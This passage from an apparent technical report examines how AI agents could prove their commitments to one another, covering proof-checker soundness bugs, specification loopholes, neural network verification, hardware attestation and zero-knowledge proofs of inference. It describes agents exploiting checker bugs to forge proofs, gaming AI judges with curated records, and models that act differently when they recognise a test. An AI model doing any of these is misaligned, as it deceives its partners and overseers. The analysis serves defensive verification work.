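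Nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the forgery. The July release notes of Lean (2026) explain that Nanoda had a different bug and that one proof could exploit both. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within about a day of the diagnosis and promised to invest in more independent checkers. Using several checkers still helps because a forger needs a flaw in each, but a forger who knows which ones the buyer uses can look for flaws in advance. A buyer could make this harder by keeping its checkers up to date and choosing among them at random.

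Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, commented that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels." An honest mathematician is very unlikely to trigger such a bug by mistake, but an author who knows about it can trigger it every time. A forged proof of a famous conjecture will attract many expert readers, whereas a forged proof in a private deal has to pass only one automatic check, and fixing the bug the next day doesn't protect a buyer who pays immediately.

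The bug in IronFleet's build tool suggests another attack. If the prover crashed, for example by running out of memory, the tool could report that a program had passed, even one that asserted something false. A hostile seller could cause such a crash by sending a proof that needs an enormous amount of memory. A buyer should therefore accept only an explicit report of success and treat any crash, timeout or unexpected message as a failed check.

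### Three commitments in formal terms

Suppose the checker works perfectly, but an agent wants to keep its commitment while giving as little as possible. How little it can give depends on the promise, which might be "cooperate in this game", "do not spend above this limit" or "honour the spirit of our agreement".

**"Cooperate in this game."** In a program game, this promise is about an output, so it is easy to formalise. A first attempt might be "my program never outputs 'defect'". A program that runs forever without any output satisfies this. A better version is:

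```
for every program b that cooperates with my program,
    my program outputs "cooperate" within one second
```

This is a good specification, but the author can still tamper with the condition. Suppose the first line required b to cooperate and also to carry a certificate that nobody issues. No program would meet the condition, so the theorem would be true but worthless, like the one about 3ˣ = 5. A simple defence is for the other player to insist on a theorem that names that player's program and has no further conditions.

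A theorem about a program can establish what the program outputs, but it can't guarantee what happens as a result. In Tennenholtz's example, cooperating means opening private disk space to public use. A program can provably output "cooperate" and open the disk, but its owner may already have filled the disk with junk. The payoffs in the table hold only if the output has its usual effect.

**"Do not spend above this limit."** The travel agency's agent has promised to spend at most €2,000 of the family's money. As with the sorting function, each condition rules out a way of cheating that the earlier ones allowed.

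| Condition added | What the agency could still do |
|---|---|
| No payment is larger than €2,000 | Make ten payments of €1,999 |
| All payments together come to at most €2,000 | Sign a contract that bills the family next month |
| Payments and signed obligations together come to at most €2,000 | Have a second agent buy the rest |
| The same limit covers every agent that acts for the agency | Use a separate company that the agency secretly controls |

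A proof can cover the first three conditions because they concern things a payment layer can record. The fourth depends on who acts for whom among the companies and people involved. The family could avoid much of this problem by giving the agency access to an account that holds only €2,000, as long as nobody can run up debts in the family's name.

The proof also has to account for how the layer stores numbers. Suppose the layer stores the running total in cents as a 32-bit number, which can hold values up to 4,294,967,295. If the agent has spent €1 and then asks to pay €42,949,671.96, the new total is one more than the layer can store, so it wraps round to 0 and the layer approves the payment. A proof that treated the total as a number of any size would miss this overflow, which is the same kind of fault as the one in Lean's runtime.

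Even a perfect spending limit does not ensure good value. The agency could stay within €2,000 and book a bad hotel that pays it a commission. The family presumably wanted to avoid this too, but avoiding it is a different promise and needs its own specification.

People add a promise to "honour the spirit of our agreement" because they know that their written terms are incomplete. One way to formalise this promise is to list more cases, such as what happens if an airline goes bankrupt or a child falls ill. Each new clause improves the contract, but a longer list can never replace the promise, because the promise was meant for the cases that nobody listed.

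Another way is to appoint an AI model as judge, as the family and the travel agency did for hotel ratings. The judge would read the record of the deal and decide whether each action was in good faith. An agent could then prove that the judge approved everything it did. But the proof would show only that the judge approved, and a self-interested agent would try to produce a record that the judge would approve. It could word its messages carefully, leave awkward facts out of the record, or try thousands of versions on its own copy of the judge. AI judges also make mistakes when no one is trying to mislead them. In one study cited by Tolmach and Klaus, they missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications.

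A third possibility is to define the spirit of the agreement as whatever both parties would have agreed to if they had thought of the case. This is close to what people mean, but proving anything about it would require a formal model of both parties' wishes. The parties may also have wanted different things from the start, as IronFleet's developers and its reviewers did, in which case the agreement has no single spirit for a theorem to capture.

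### Negotiating the specification

Supporters of proof can reply that much useful business doesn't depend on the spirit of an agreement. Lorica gives the example of a payment system where money must not disappear during a transfer and no transaction may be charged twice. Both requirements are precise enough to prove and would matter to strangers who want to trade. The four properties that DeepMind's agents proved about Signal are also narrow, and many people rely on them. An agent could prove a few promises like these and leave the rest of the deal to deposits, reputation or the courts.

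Supporters can also point out that two agents can draft a specification together, with each looking for gaps that would hurt its own owner. Most software teams write and review their own specifications, and their members may all overlook the same thing. A buyer that stands to lose money has a strong reason to find what the seller left out.

A tool built by Fonseca and colleagues suggests how a buyer's agent could search for gaps in a specification. It makes random changes to a verified program, mostly by switching parts of it off, and checks whether the proof still goes through. If a damaged version passes, the specification probably has a gap. In tests on three parts of IronFleet, the tool needed an average of 18 attempts to find a damaging change that passed in one part, 377 in another and 8,015 in the third. A person had to tell it which functions to alter, but a capable AI agent could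 probably choose them itself and make better guesses than random changes.

Fonseca and colleagues also tested the specification by proving what follows from it. IronFleet came with a simple counter that should go up by one with each request. They proved that, under the specification, a single request could take the counter to any value, which confirmed that the specification allowed duplicates. A buyer's agent could use the same method on a draft contract, trying to prove that the seller could keep every term and still deliver nothing. If the agent succeeded, it would ask for another condition. It could also ask for an example run in which the seller meets the specification and the goods arrive, to catch any condition that nothing can satisfy.

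Negotiation works less well when one side is much more capable. The stronger agent may notice a gap that the weaker one misses and has no reason to mention it. Two agents built on the same model may share blind spots, in which case neither will notice the gap. Each new condition also needs a new proof, which may take hours or days even with AI.

Standard specifications would reduce both the delay and the stronger side's advantage, because many parties would have examined them before any particular deal. They would also be more attractive targets, since anyone who found a gap in a standard spending limit could use it against everyone who relied on that limit. After the first few losses, though, the other users would have good reason to find and close the gap for everyone, whereas a gap in a private agreement might never be found.

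## What can be proved about a trained neural network

A specification is of little use if nobody can prove that the agent meets it. AI can now often write the proof when ordinary code enforces the promise. If the promise instead depends on behavior the agent learned in training, the proof has to be about a neural network, which is a different kind of task.

### Why a proof about the code is not enough

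The program that runs a network loads the weights, combines them with the input in a fixed order and outputs the result. A simple version is about a thousand lines long, and the AI agents that proved properties of Signal's encryption could probably prove that it does the arithmetic correctly. But the same program can run any network of the same design. Depending on the weights, the agent might never pay before delivery, or it might pay anyone who asks twice. The proof holds either way, so a partner can't use it to predict what the agent will choose.

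A useful theorem has to cover the program and the weights together. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the general form, where f is the function that the network computes, X is a set of inputs and ψ is the property:

> For every x in X, f(x) has the property ψ.

A verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lacks the property. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property. Most research concerns local robustness, which means the network's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly, for example when each pixel of a photograph gets a little lighter or darker.

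### A network of two neurons

Many networks use neurons that pass a positive number on unchanged and replace a negative number with zero. Such a neuron is "on" when its number is positive and "off" otherwise. Here is a network with one input, x, and two of these neurons, a and b:

```
a = max(0, 2x)
b = max(0, 4x − 2)
y = a − b
```

Suppose a number x between −1 and 1 summarizes a supplier's message, and the agent pays before delivery if the network's output y is above 1.2. To prove that the agent never pays early, a verifier has to show that y is at most 1.2 for every x in that range. It can do this exactly by going through the combinations of on and off states of the neurons.

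| a | b | Values of x | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 to 0.5 | 2x | 1 |
| on | on | 0.5 to 1 | 2 − 2x | 1 |
| off | on | none | | |

Within each row, y follows one simple formula, so its largest value is easy to find. The last combination never occurs, because b is on only when x is above 0.5, where a is also on. So y never exceeds 1, and the agent keeps its promise.

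The number of on/off combinations doubles with every extra neuron. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, has 300 neurons in each network, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Reluplex, a verifier published in 2017, avoided most of them by choosing between on and off for a neuron only when the search needed it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the original checks on these networks still took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools completed all 186 checks with a time limit of under two minutes per check.

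No improvement of this kind is likely to work for every network. The Reluplex paper proved that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that solved it quickly for every network could also be used to solve many other hard problems quickly, including many in scheduling and route planning. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, such as "p or q or not r". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes max(0, r − p − q) outputs 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. A network can encode the whole puzzle with one neuron for each condition, plus two for each variable to exclude values between 0 and 1. Proving that no input satisfies every condition is then the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution. Ladner and colleagues' competition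 used 100 networks built on this principle, with up to 100 variables, and four tools got all of them right, so a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be manageable in many particular cases.

### Bounding the output

Another method needs less computation because it computes limits on the output without going through the combinations. In the simplest version, interval bound propagation, the verifier works out the range of each neuron separately. In the example, a and b each lie between 0 and 2, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak to establish the promise, because the method does not account for a reaching 2 only when x is 1, where b is also 2 and cancels it.

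The CROWN family of methods keeps track of such connections by bounding each neuron with a straight line in x:

1. As x goes from −1 to 1, a goes from 0 to 2 and never rises above the line between those two points. So a ≤ x + 1.
2. A neuron's output is never less than its input multiplied by a fraction between 0 and 1. With the fraction ¼, this gives b ≥ ¼(4x − 2), or b ≥ x − 0.5.
3. Subtracting, y ≤ (x + 1) − (x − 0.5) = 1.5.

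The bound has improved from 2 to 1.5, and no other fraction gives a better one. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for the best fractions automatically. But 1.5 is still above 1.2, so the verifier has not proved the promise. It has not found a counterexample either, so it returns "unknown".

The verifier can now split the problem at neuron a. If a is off, x is at most 0, so b is off too and y is 0. If a is on, then a is exactly 2x. Taking the fraction ½ for b gives b ≥ 2x − 1, so y ≤ 1. In both cases y is below 1.2, so the proof is complete after one split, without a search through all the combinations. This method is called branch and bound. The strongest verifier, α,β-CROWN, handles thousands of such subproblems at once on a graphics processor.

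Bounds get looser as networks get deeper, because each layer's bounds are computed from the loose bounds of the layer before. Vorobyov and Ilyushin illustrate this with a layer that replaces two numbers with their sum and their difference. Two such layers in a row double each number. If both numbers start between −1 and 1, the true range after two layers is −2 to 2, but interval bounds give −4 to 4. The gap grows quickly as the layers are repeated.

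| Layers | True range | Range from interval bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 to 2 | −4 to 4 |
| 10 | −32 to 32 | −1,024 to 1,024 |
| 20 | −1,024 to 1,024 | −1,048,576 to 1,048,576 |

CROWN would be exact for this example because it contains no neurons that switch on and off. In a real network, each such neuron can add some slack, like the difference between 1.5 and 1 above, and later layers may multiply it. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also measured the effect of replacing some of CROWN's bounds with looser interval bounds in networks that recognise handwritten digits. The effect on the final bounds was negligible with two layers, but reached 5.6 with four and 792 with six.

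### What verifiers could handle in 2026

VNN-COMP, an annual competition, runs rival verifiers on a shared set of problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers eight teams and 16 main sets of problems. The 2026 competition had eleven teams and 24 main sets, with 3,373 problems in total. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. Results varied widely with the type of network.

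| Networks | Weights in each | Property | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence get the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice obeys a rule across a range of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny pixel changes leave the label the same | 123 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Small pixel changes leave the label the same | 177 of 200 |
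| VGG16 | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them leave the label the same | 18 of 18 |

The difficulty of verifying a network evidently depends on more than its number of weights. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, yet the winner proved every property of it. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller but were much harder to verify. They have the same basic design as language models, which includes operations more complicated than max(0, z), and the verifier has to bound these too. The people who set these problems had already made the transformers shallower and narrower than usual and replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. The resulting networks label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. However, the problem-setters had also removed the properties that a basic version of CROWN could prove, so the winner would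 have done better on a random selection.

One tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 transformer properties. This may be correct, but the problem-setters had left out properties with known counterexamples, so a false report of success could go unnoticed. Ladner and colleagues count ten incorrect or unsupported answers by ACT on other problems. The winning tool made one mistake, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

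Such mistakes matter more between agents with opposed interests than in a competition. An agent can check another's proof in Lean, but the competition requires tools to give only a verdict when they find that a property holds. An agent given only a verdict would have to trust the tool or run it again. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

A frontier agent such as Kimi K2, the open-weight model from 2025 that wrote programs for the Coin Game, has about a trillion weights, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16. It is also a transformer, a type of network that proved hard to verify even at less than a ten-millionth of that size.

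### From small regions to every message

Even a verifier that could handle a trillion weights would have to prove a different kind of property. Most of the image results concern small changes to one picture, whereas a promise never to pay early has to hold for every message anyone might send. There are far too many messages to check one by one, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to check every one. The alternative is to reason about large groups of texts together, but larger groups produce looser bounds.

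Researchers have begun to try this on GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model whose smallest version has 124 million weights. A network represents each token as a list of numbers, and *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether the model's most likely next token stays the same when those numbers change by up to 0.002. The method initially found that it did for 54% of 50 sample texts. Random tests contradicted some of the method's bounds, so the researchers added a larger safety margin, which eliminated the contradictions but lowered the success rate to 40%. Because the margin is based on testing, the result is strong evidence but not strictly a proof. A change of 0.002 is also probably too small to turn one word into another.

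With larger changes, the property is often false. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token 21% of the time. GPT-2 is an old and weak model, and a different next word can be harmless, but the sentence filters in the competition show the same problem. These filters are small networks that could screen messages to a chatbot, for example to recognise when a user asks whether it is a robot. For each sentence, the problem-setters generated rewordings, had a language model turn them into lists of numbers, and drew the smallest box around those lists. The filter was supposed to give every point in the box the same label.

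The winning verifier proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. Some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, since a box contains many points besides the rewordings. But the property as stated is false for those 662 boxes, so no verifier can prove it. Similarly, an agent that has learned not to pay early could easily refuse in every test and still pay when it receives some strange message, in which case no proof of the promise exists. The proofs for the 418 boxes don't cover the language model that turned the sentences into numbers.

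### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Bound propagation uses a network's arithmetic but no explanation of what that arithmetic is for. If people understood how a network reaches its answers, they might be able to write a much shorter proof, as they do for ordinary programs. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on a very small scale in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 transformers, with about 8,300 weights each, to pick out the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

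The networks use a simple method. A transformer gives different amounts of attention to different parts of its input, and these gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. They then copied what they were attending to into the output. With the input 12, 40, 7 and 43, for example, 43 gets about 40 times as much attention as 40 and vastly more than 12 or 7.

Gross and colleagues used this knowledge to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy. For the longest proof, they ran a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs. For a shorter one, they used the fact that attention produces a weighted average. This means that if a network is right on certain simplified inputs, each with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied inputs they represent. For still shorter proofs, they replaced parts of the network with simple approximations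 and bounded the error.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Try only the simplified inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation, with careful limits on the error | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Approximate one part of the network, with a cruder limit on the error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first, and the accuracy it establishes is less than five percentage points lower. The approach can fail, as in the last row, where the networks are just as accurate as before but the proof can no longer establish that.

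The failure arises because the explanation covers only the clear pattern in each part of the network and leaves out a small remainder that looks like noise. In practice these remainders mostly cancel out or do no harm, but without a reason why they do, a proof has to allow for the worst possible combination. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices (tables of weights) separately, the worst-case error in their product was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation, at least none that people could understand, of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. Their networks had one layer, and a frontier model has far more.

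A guarantee of average accuracy would also be weaker than most commitments. If an agent provably kept its promise on 95% of inputs, its owner could search the other 5% for instructions that make it break the promise. The guarantee would be useful mainly where neither side can influence the inputs.

Gross and colleagues suggested that later work might replace worst-case limits with estimates of typical behavior. That could make the method practical for larger networks, but a partner would no longer have a proof in the usual sense. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which cites two later studies that use the method, describes it as a valuable way to grade explanations of how networks work, because a more faithful explanation gives a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof.

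### Replacing the network with code

Tegmark's proposal, mentioned earlier, is to extract what a network has learned into ordinary code and prove things about the code. The networks that pick the largest number show both the appeal and the difficulty. The program that they approximate takes one line:

```
return max(n1, n2, n3, n4)
```

This line of code is easy to prove correct. But an average network from the experiment gives the wrong answer on about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, so the proof does not apply to the network. One solution is to run the code instead of the network, which works if the code captures everything useful that the network does. Otherwise somebody has to prove that the network and the code agree, which has the same difficulties as proving other theorems about a network.

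So far, people have extracted only small programs from trained networks. Gross and colleagues mention concurrent work by Michaud and colleagues, who automatically turned trained two-dimensional recurrent networks into programs. These networks read their input one item at a time and keep only two numbers in memory. Negotiation and judgement of character are much harder to write as programs, and it is unclear whether a program that captured them would be any easier to verify than the weights.

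Researchers have gone much further with partial substitutes. To interpret large language models, they train stand-in networks that each imitate a single layer. A stand-in has parts called features, only a few of which are active at any moment, and people can label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. A partner might hope to read an agent's intentions from these labels.

Ladner and Althoff tested how far such stand-ins can be trusted. In one example, slightly rewording a sentence about culturing a pathogen changed its features to ones about workplace culture, so an inspector relying on those features would have let a dangerous request through. Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to bound the difference between single layers of GPT-2 and their stand-ins for all inputs in a region around each sample sentence. The bounds were large and grew in the later layers. Attacks on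 the stand-ins found actual differences that also grew, so loose bounds do not explain the growth.

Retraining a stand-in with verification in mind cut the proven limit on its error by about 90%. Even then, only two or three of the 20 most active features could be proved to stay in the top 20 when the input changed. Ladner and Althoff hope to verify a whole language model by proving something about each layer and linking the results. For this to work, the outputs allowed by one proof must fall within the inputs covered by the next. They have not managed this yet. For one middle layer of GPT-2, the region they could cover was about five times too small.

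Extraction would be most valuable for promises that nobody knows how to write directly as code, but so far there is little sign that it works for those.

### Asking the agent to justify its answer

A partner may be able to check a particular answer without examining the agent's weights, by questioning the agent about it. In the 1980s computer scientists invented interactive proofs, in which a weak but trustworthy verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. Suppose the prover claims that two road maps show different networks of roads, and the verifier can't tell whether one is a redrawing of the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the maps at random, redraws it with a scrambled layout and asks which one it was. A powerful prover can always answer correctly if the networks differ, but it can only guess if they are the same, in which case its chance of guessing right 20 times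 in a row is less than one in a million.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2025), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, study versions in which both sides are neural networks that learn how to question and answer. In their main example, a powerful AI system has written some code, and a weaker, trusted system has to decide whether the code does what a description in ordinary language asks for. They use two standard conditions:

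- Completeness: if the answer is right, the verifier accepts it with probability at least 1 − c.
- Soundness: if the answer is wrong, the verifier rejects it with probability at least 1 − s, whatever the prover does.

The errors c and s must add up to less than 1. A sum of at most ⅔ would meet the earlier threshold for deterring cheating in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The soundness condition is attractive because it holds for every possible prover. The verifier therefore needs no information about the prover's weights, just as a proof checker needs no information about the proof's author. Hammond and Adam-Day also describe zero-knowledge versions, in which the verifier learns only whether the answer is right.

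But the verifier checks only one answer at a time. Even if it is convinced that one piece of code meets its description, it has no guarantee about the next piece or about what the prover will do after the conversation ends. Two agents could use the method to check each proposed action, but not to establish a general rule about each other's future behaviour.

It is also hard to prove that a neural verifier is sound. In the road map example, a short mathematical argument shows that a liar will probably fail. A neural verifier learns its questions from examples, and training normally reduces its average error, while soundness concerns the worst prover it could meet. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a protocol is valid exactly when the prover's and verifier's strategies form an approximate equilibrium of a game in which the verifier commits to its strategy and the prover then chooses the best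 response. They describe finding such an equilibrium as far from straightforward. Proving that a trained verifier had reached one would require showing that no possible series of messages fools it too often, which is again a claim about a neural network on an enormous set of inputs.

### Whether cheaper proofs help

AI has made proofs about software much easier to produce, and it has started to build verifiers for neural networks too. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, was built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code. It settled 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, which draws on years of research by several universities. But Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, and it had trouble with the same kinds of problems as the winner. On the vision transformers, it proved 111 of 200 properties, while the winner proved 123.

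More labour helps when a short proof exists but is hard to find. This is usually the case with software, because a programmer generally has some reason to think the code works, and a proof spells out that reason. Training adjusts a network's weights until the results are good, which needn't produce any reason that a proof could use. If Gross and colleagues are right about the unexplained remainders, a thousand AI agents looking for a short proof about a large network may all fail because none exists.

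Complexity theory gives some support to this worry. A counterexample is always short, since it is a single input on which anyone can run the network, but a proof that none exists may be far longer. If the classes NP and coNP differ, as is widely believed, then in any proof system some true properties of networks have shortest proofs that grow faster than any fixed power of the network's size. The useful properties of a frontier model may not be among them, but nobody can count on finding short proofs of those properties just because they are true.

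AI could still help by finding structure that people have missed. Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies for their tiny networks, and AI agents could try many more on larger ones. Agents could also help developers train networks that are easier to verify, though so far such training has greatly reduced performance. The 2026 competition included networks trained to make it easier to prove that small pixel changes won't alter their labels. One of them, designed to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of a pixel's full range, labels 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier could prove that its label stays correct under such changes for 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes four times as large, these figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A company that built its negotiating agent this way would probably have a worse negotiator and would still be far from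 a proof that covered every message.

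## Whether the agent that acts is the one that was checked

Even a correct proof about a program helps a partner only if that program is the one that runs. This is true by assumption in program games, but a dishonest company could publish a proof about one program and run another on its own servers.

A provider may also switch programs just to save money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists hidden changes a provider might make when its servers are busy: using a smaller model, storing the weights less precisely, skipping layers, cutting reasoning time or sending a stored answer to a similar question. Customers who see only the replies are unlikely to notice occasional changes.

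### Why a fingerprint of the weights is not enough

One remedy is for the company to publish a hash, or fingerprint, of the weights. This is a short number that changes if anything in the file changes, and nobody knows how to make a second file with the same hash. Cryptographers say that the company has "committed" to the weights, but this only ties it to a particular file and does not guarantee what the agent will do.

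An agent with the right weights can still behave differently from the one a partner examined. For example, a model might give "refuse" a probability of 95% and "pay" 5% when a supplier asks for early payment. If the software always picks the likelier reply, the agent never pays early. If it draws replies at random according to their probabilities, the agent pays one time in twenty. The owner could also change the instructions, connect a new payment tool or add a note to the agent's memory that this supplier always gets paid in advance. None of these changes affects the fingerprint of the weights.

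Song therefore proposes a fingerprint of the whole configuration, including the number format, the hidden instructions and the rules for choosing each token. The design also links the hidden state of a conversation from one reply to the next, so the provider cannot replace that state halfway through. A partner still needs a way to check that the machine at the other end is using the fingerprinted configuration.

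### How attestation works

A buyer's agent could use attestation, a signed statement from hardware about the software it is running, to check a seller's server as follows.

1. As the server loads the program, the processor measures it, which means computing its fingerprint.
2. The program creates a secret key and a matching public key. The secret key stays in memory that the server's operator cannot read.
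3. The buyer sends a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement, the public key and the random number.
5. The buyer checks that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the random number is the right one and that the measurement is the one it expected.

The random number prevents the seller from sending an old report. The public key ties later messages to the measured program, since only that program can sign with the matching secret key. The buyer can learn which measurement to expect by compiling the published source code itself, provided that the same source always compiles to an identical file.

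A large model needs this protection on its graphics processors (GPUs) too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system in which an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs each produce a report. The hardware also encrypts the data that moves between them, so the operator can run the model but cannot read or alter it.

The measurement covers only the software that the machine loads at launch, not the messages, search results and notes in memory that arrive later. A developer can have the program add a fingerprint of its current instructions to every reply, but the partner then has to judge whether those instructions are harmless.

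### The price of attestation and the trust it needs

Attestation now adds little overhead. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, measured a slowdown of about 1–3% on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs when the system was well configured. Unpatched software and unsuitable workloads raised it to 30–40%. On the older H100, Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found a slowdown of 4–8%. Most of this slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that its attestation layer caused no further slowdown once a model was running on protected hardware.

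Large companies have started to use or study such systems, mainly to protect their customers' data. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* mentions Google's Private AI Compute, an attested service from November 2025. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design in which only servers that prove they are trustworthy can read a user's data. A trading partner could use the same kind of report to check which program it is dealing with.

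The partner has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the seller. Song lists the things to be trusted as the manufacturer's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through timing or power use, for example. Researchers with physical access have broken this kind of hardware, and noze adds that the H100's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks. This gap is serious when the two parties are rivals, because a seller that wants to cheat may own the machine it would have to attack. Running the program in a third company's data centre helps, since the seller would then need an accomplice there.

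### Proving a single run

A zero-knowledge proof of inference proves that a network with a given fingerprint turned a given input into a given reply, without revealing the weights or requiring a trusted chip. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes a simple version.

1. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the weights.
2. The provider runs the network on the other party's input and fingerprints the output of every layer.
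3. For each layer, it produces a proof that the published weights turn that layer's input into its output.
4. The verifier checks each proof, checks that each layer's output is the next layer's input, and checks that the last output matches the reply.

It may seem odd that the verifier can do this with much less work than running the network. A network spends most of its time multiplying matrices, and there is an old shortcut for checking such products, which Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, also discuss. Here a prover claims that W times X equals Y:

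```
W = 1  2      X = 5  6      Y = 19  22
    3  4          7  8          43  50
```

The verifier picks random multipliers for the rows, say 1 and 10. The first row of Y plus ten times the second is (449, 522). Combining the rows of W in the same way gives (31, 42), and multiplying this by X also gives (449, 522), so the claim passes. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, the combined rows of Y would have been (449, 532) and the check would have failed. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, computing the full product the ordinary way takes 10¹² multiplications, while the check takes about 3 × 10⁸. This check requires the verifier to have a copy of W. Modern proof systems use related ideas, but the verifier needs only the fingerprint and a proof from the party that holds the weights.

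In 2024, zkLLM became the first system to handle large language models in this way. According to *DiFR* (2025), it took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described such proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model. By November, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) had reduced the slowdown to between 41 and 50 times. The table's zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). The three systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

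| Source | Weights | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024, in Anchuri and colleagues | 7 billion | One pass through the network | 388 s | 2.4 s |
| Lim and Yong, September 2026 | 70 billion | 5 of the 163 parts of a run | 1,259 s | 46 s |
| Solberg, November 2026 | 32 billion | A whole run of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 19 s |

Solberg needed one GPU and puts the cost of the 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

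Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which does hide the weights. Solberg reports that it works on a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times the resources needed to run the model.

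Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that FlashProve doesn't check where a reply should have ended, so a reply that somebody cut short passes as a genuine shorter one. In a negotiation, "We accept, provided you deliver by Friday" could arrive as "We accept", with a valid proof. Solberg's proof covers the end of the reply and the random numbers that the model used to choose its words, which come from a seed that the provider didn't select. Without this check on the random numbers, a provider could generate twenty replies and send the one it liked best, with a genuine proof.

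For an agent, the wait is a bigger obstacle than the price. If an agent calls its model 50 times before agreeing to a purchase, proofs at Solberg's rate would cost about $3 but take 77 minutes on one GPU. Proofs take longer for longer inputs, and one for 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered proofs of inference, and rated the technique "Requires R&D".

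### What a proof of inference leaves open

These proofs show which computation ran, but not whether it was a good one. A model that cheats at every opportunity also has a fingerprint, and its owner can prove that each dishonest reply came from that model. Lim and Yong write that a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name". Song excludes whether outside tools return true information, so a model could make an honest decision from a false delivery record and the proof would still pass. A proof of inference also covers only a finished run, so it can't show that an agent will keep a promise in future runs.

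The main use of confirming an agent's identity is to let people apply what they learned about it earlier to the agent that acts now. If a laboratory has tested a model a thousand times, a partner can check that the same model signed today's contract. This stops a company from sending a well-behaved model to the laboratory and a different one to the negotiation, but it doesn't solve the problem of agents that behave differently when they recognise a test.

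Several methods save computation by checking only a random part of the run, which makes them much less useful for commitments. In Lim and Yong's largest experiment, the provider fixed the fingerprints between all 163 parts of the run. It then had to prove the first part, the last part and three others picked at random from the remaining 161. If exactly one of those 161 is wrong, the check catches it 1.9% of the time. With the payoffs used earlier, B had to catch a third of all cheats to deter cheating, which would require checking 54 random parts instead of three.

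The parts to check must also be chosen by someone other than the provider, after the provider has fixed its fingerprints. If the provider can work out which parts the verifier will pick, it can keep altering a forged run until the forged part is not among them. With GPT-2, each attempt took only 12.5 milliseconds.

Partial checks work well against a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model, because nearly every part of the run will be wrong. Anchuri and colleagues designed their method for this case and cut the proving time from minutes to milliseconds. Song's default settings let a provider replace almost half the tokens in a reply without being caught. A customer worried about a cheaper model may accept that. But changing one token can turn "reject" into "accept", so agents that rely on each other's replies should require a proof of the whole run.

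### Why identical models give different replies

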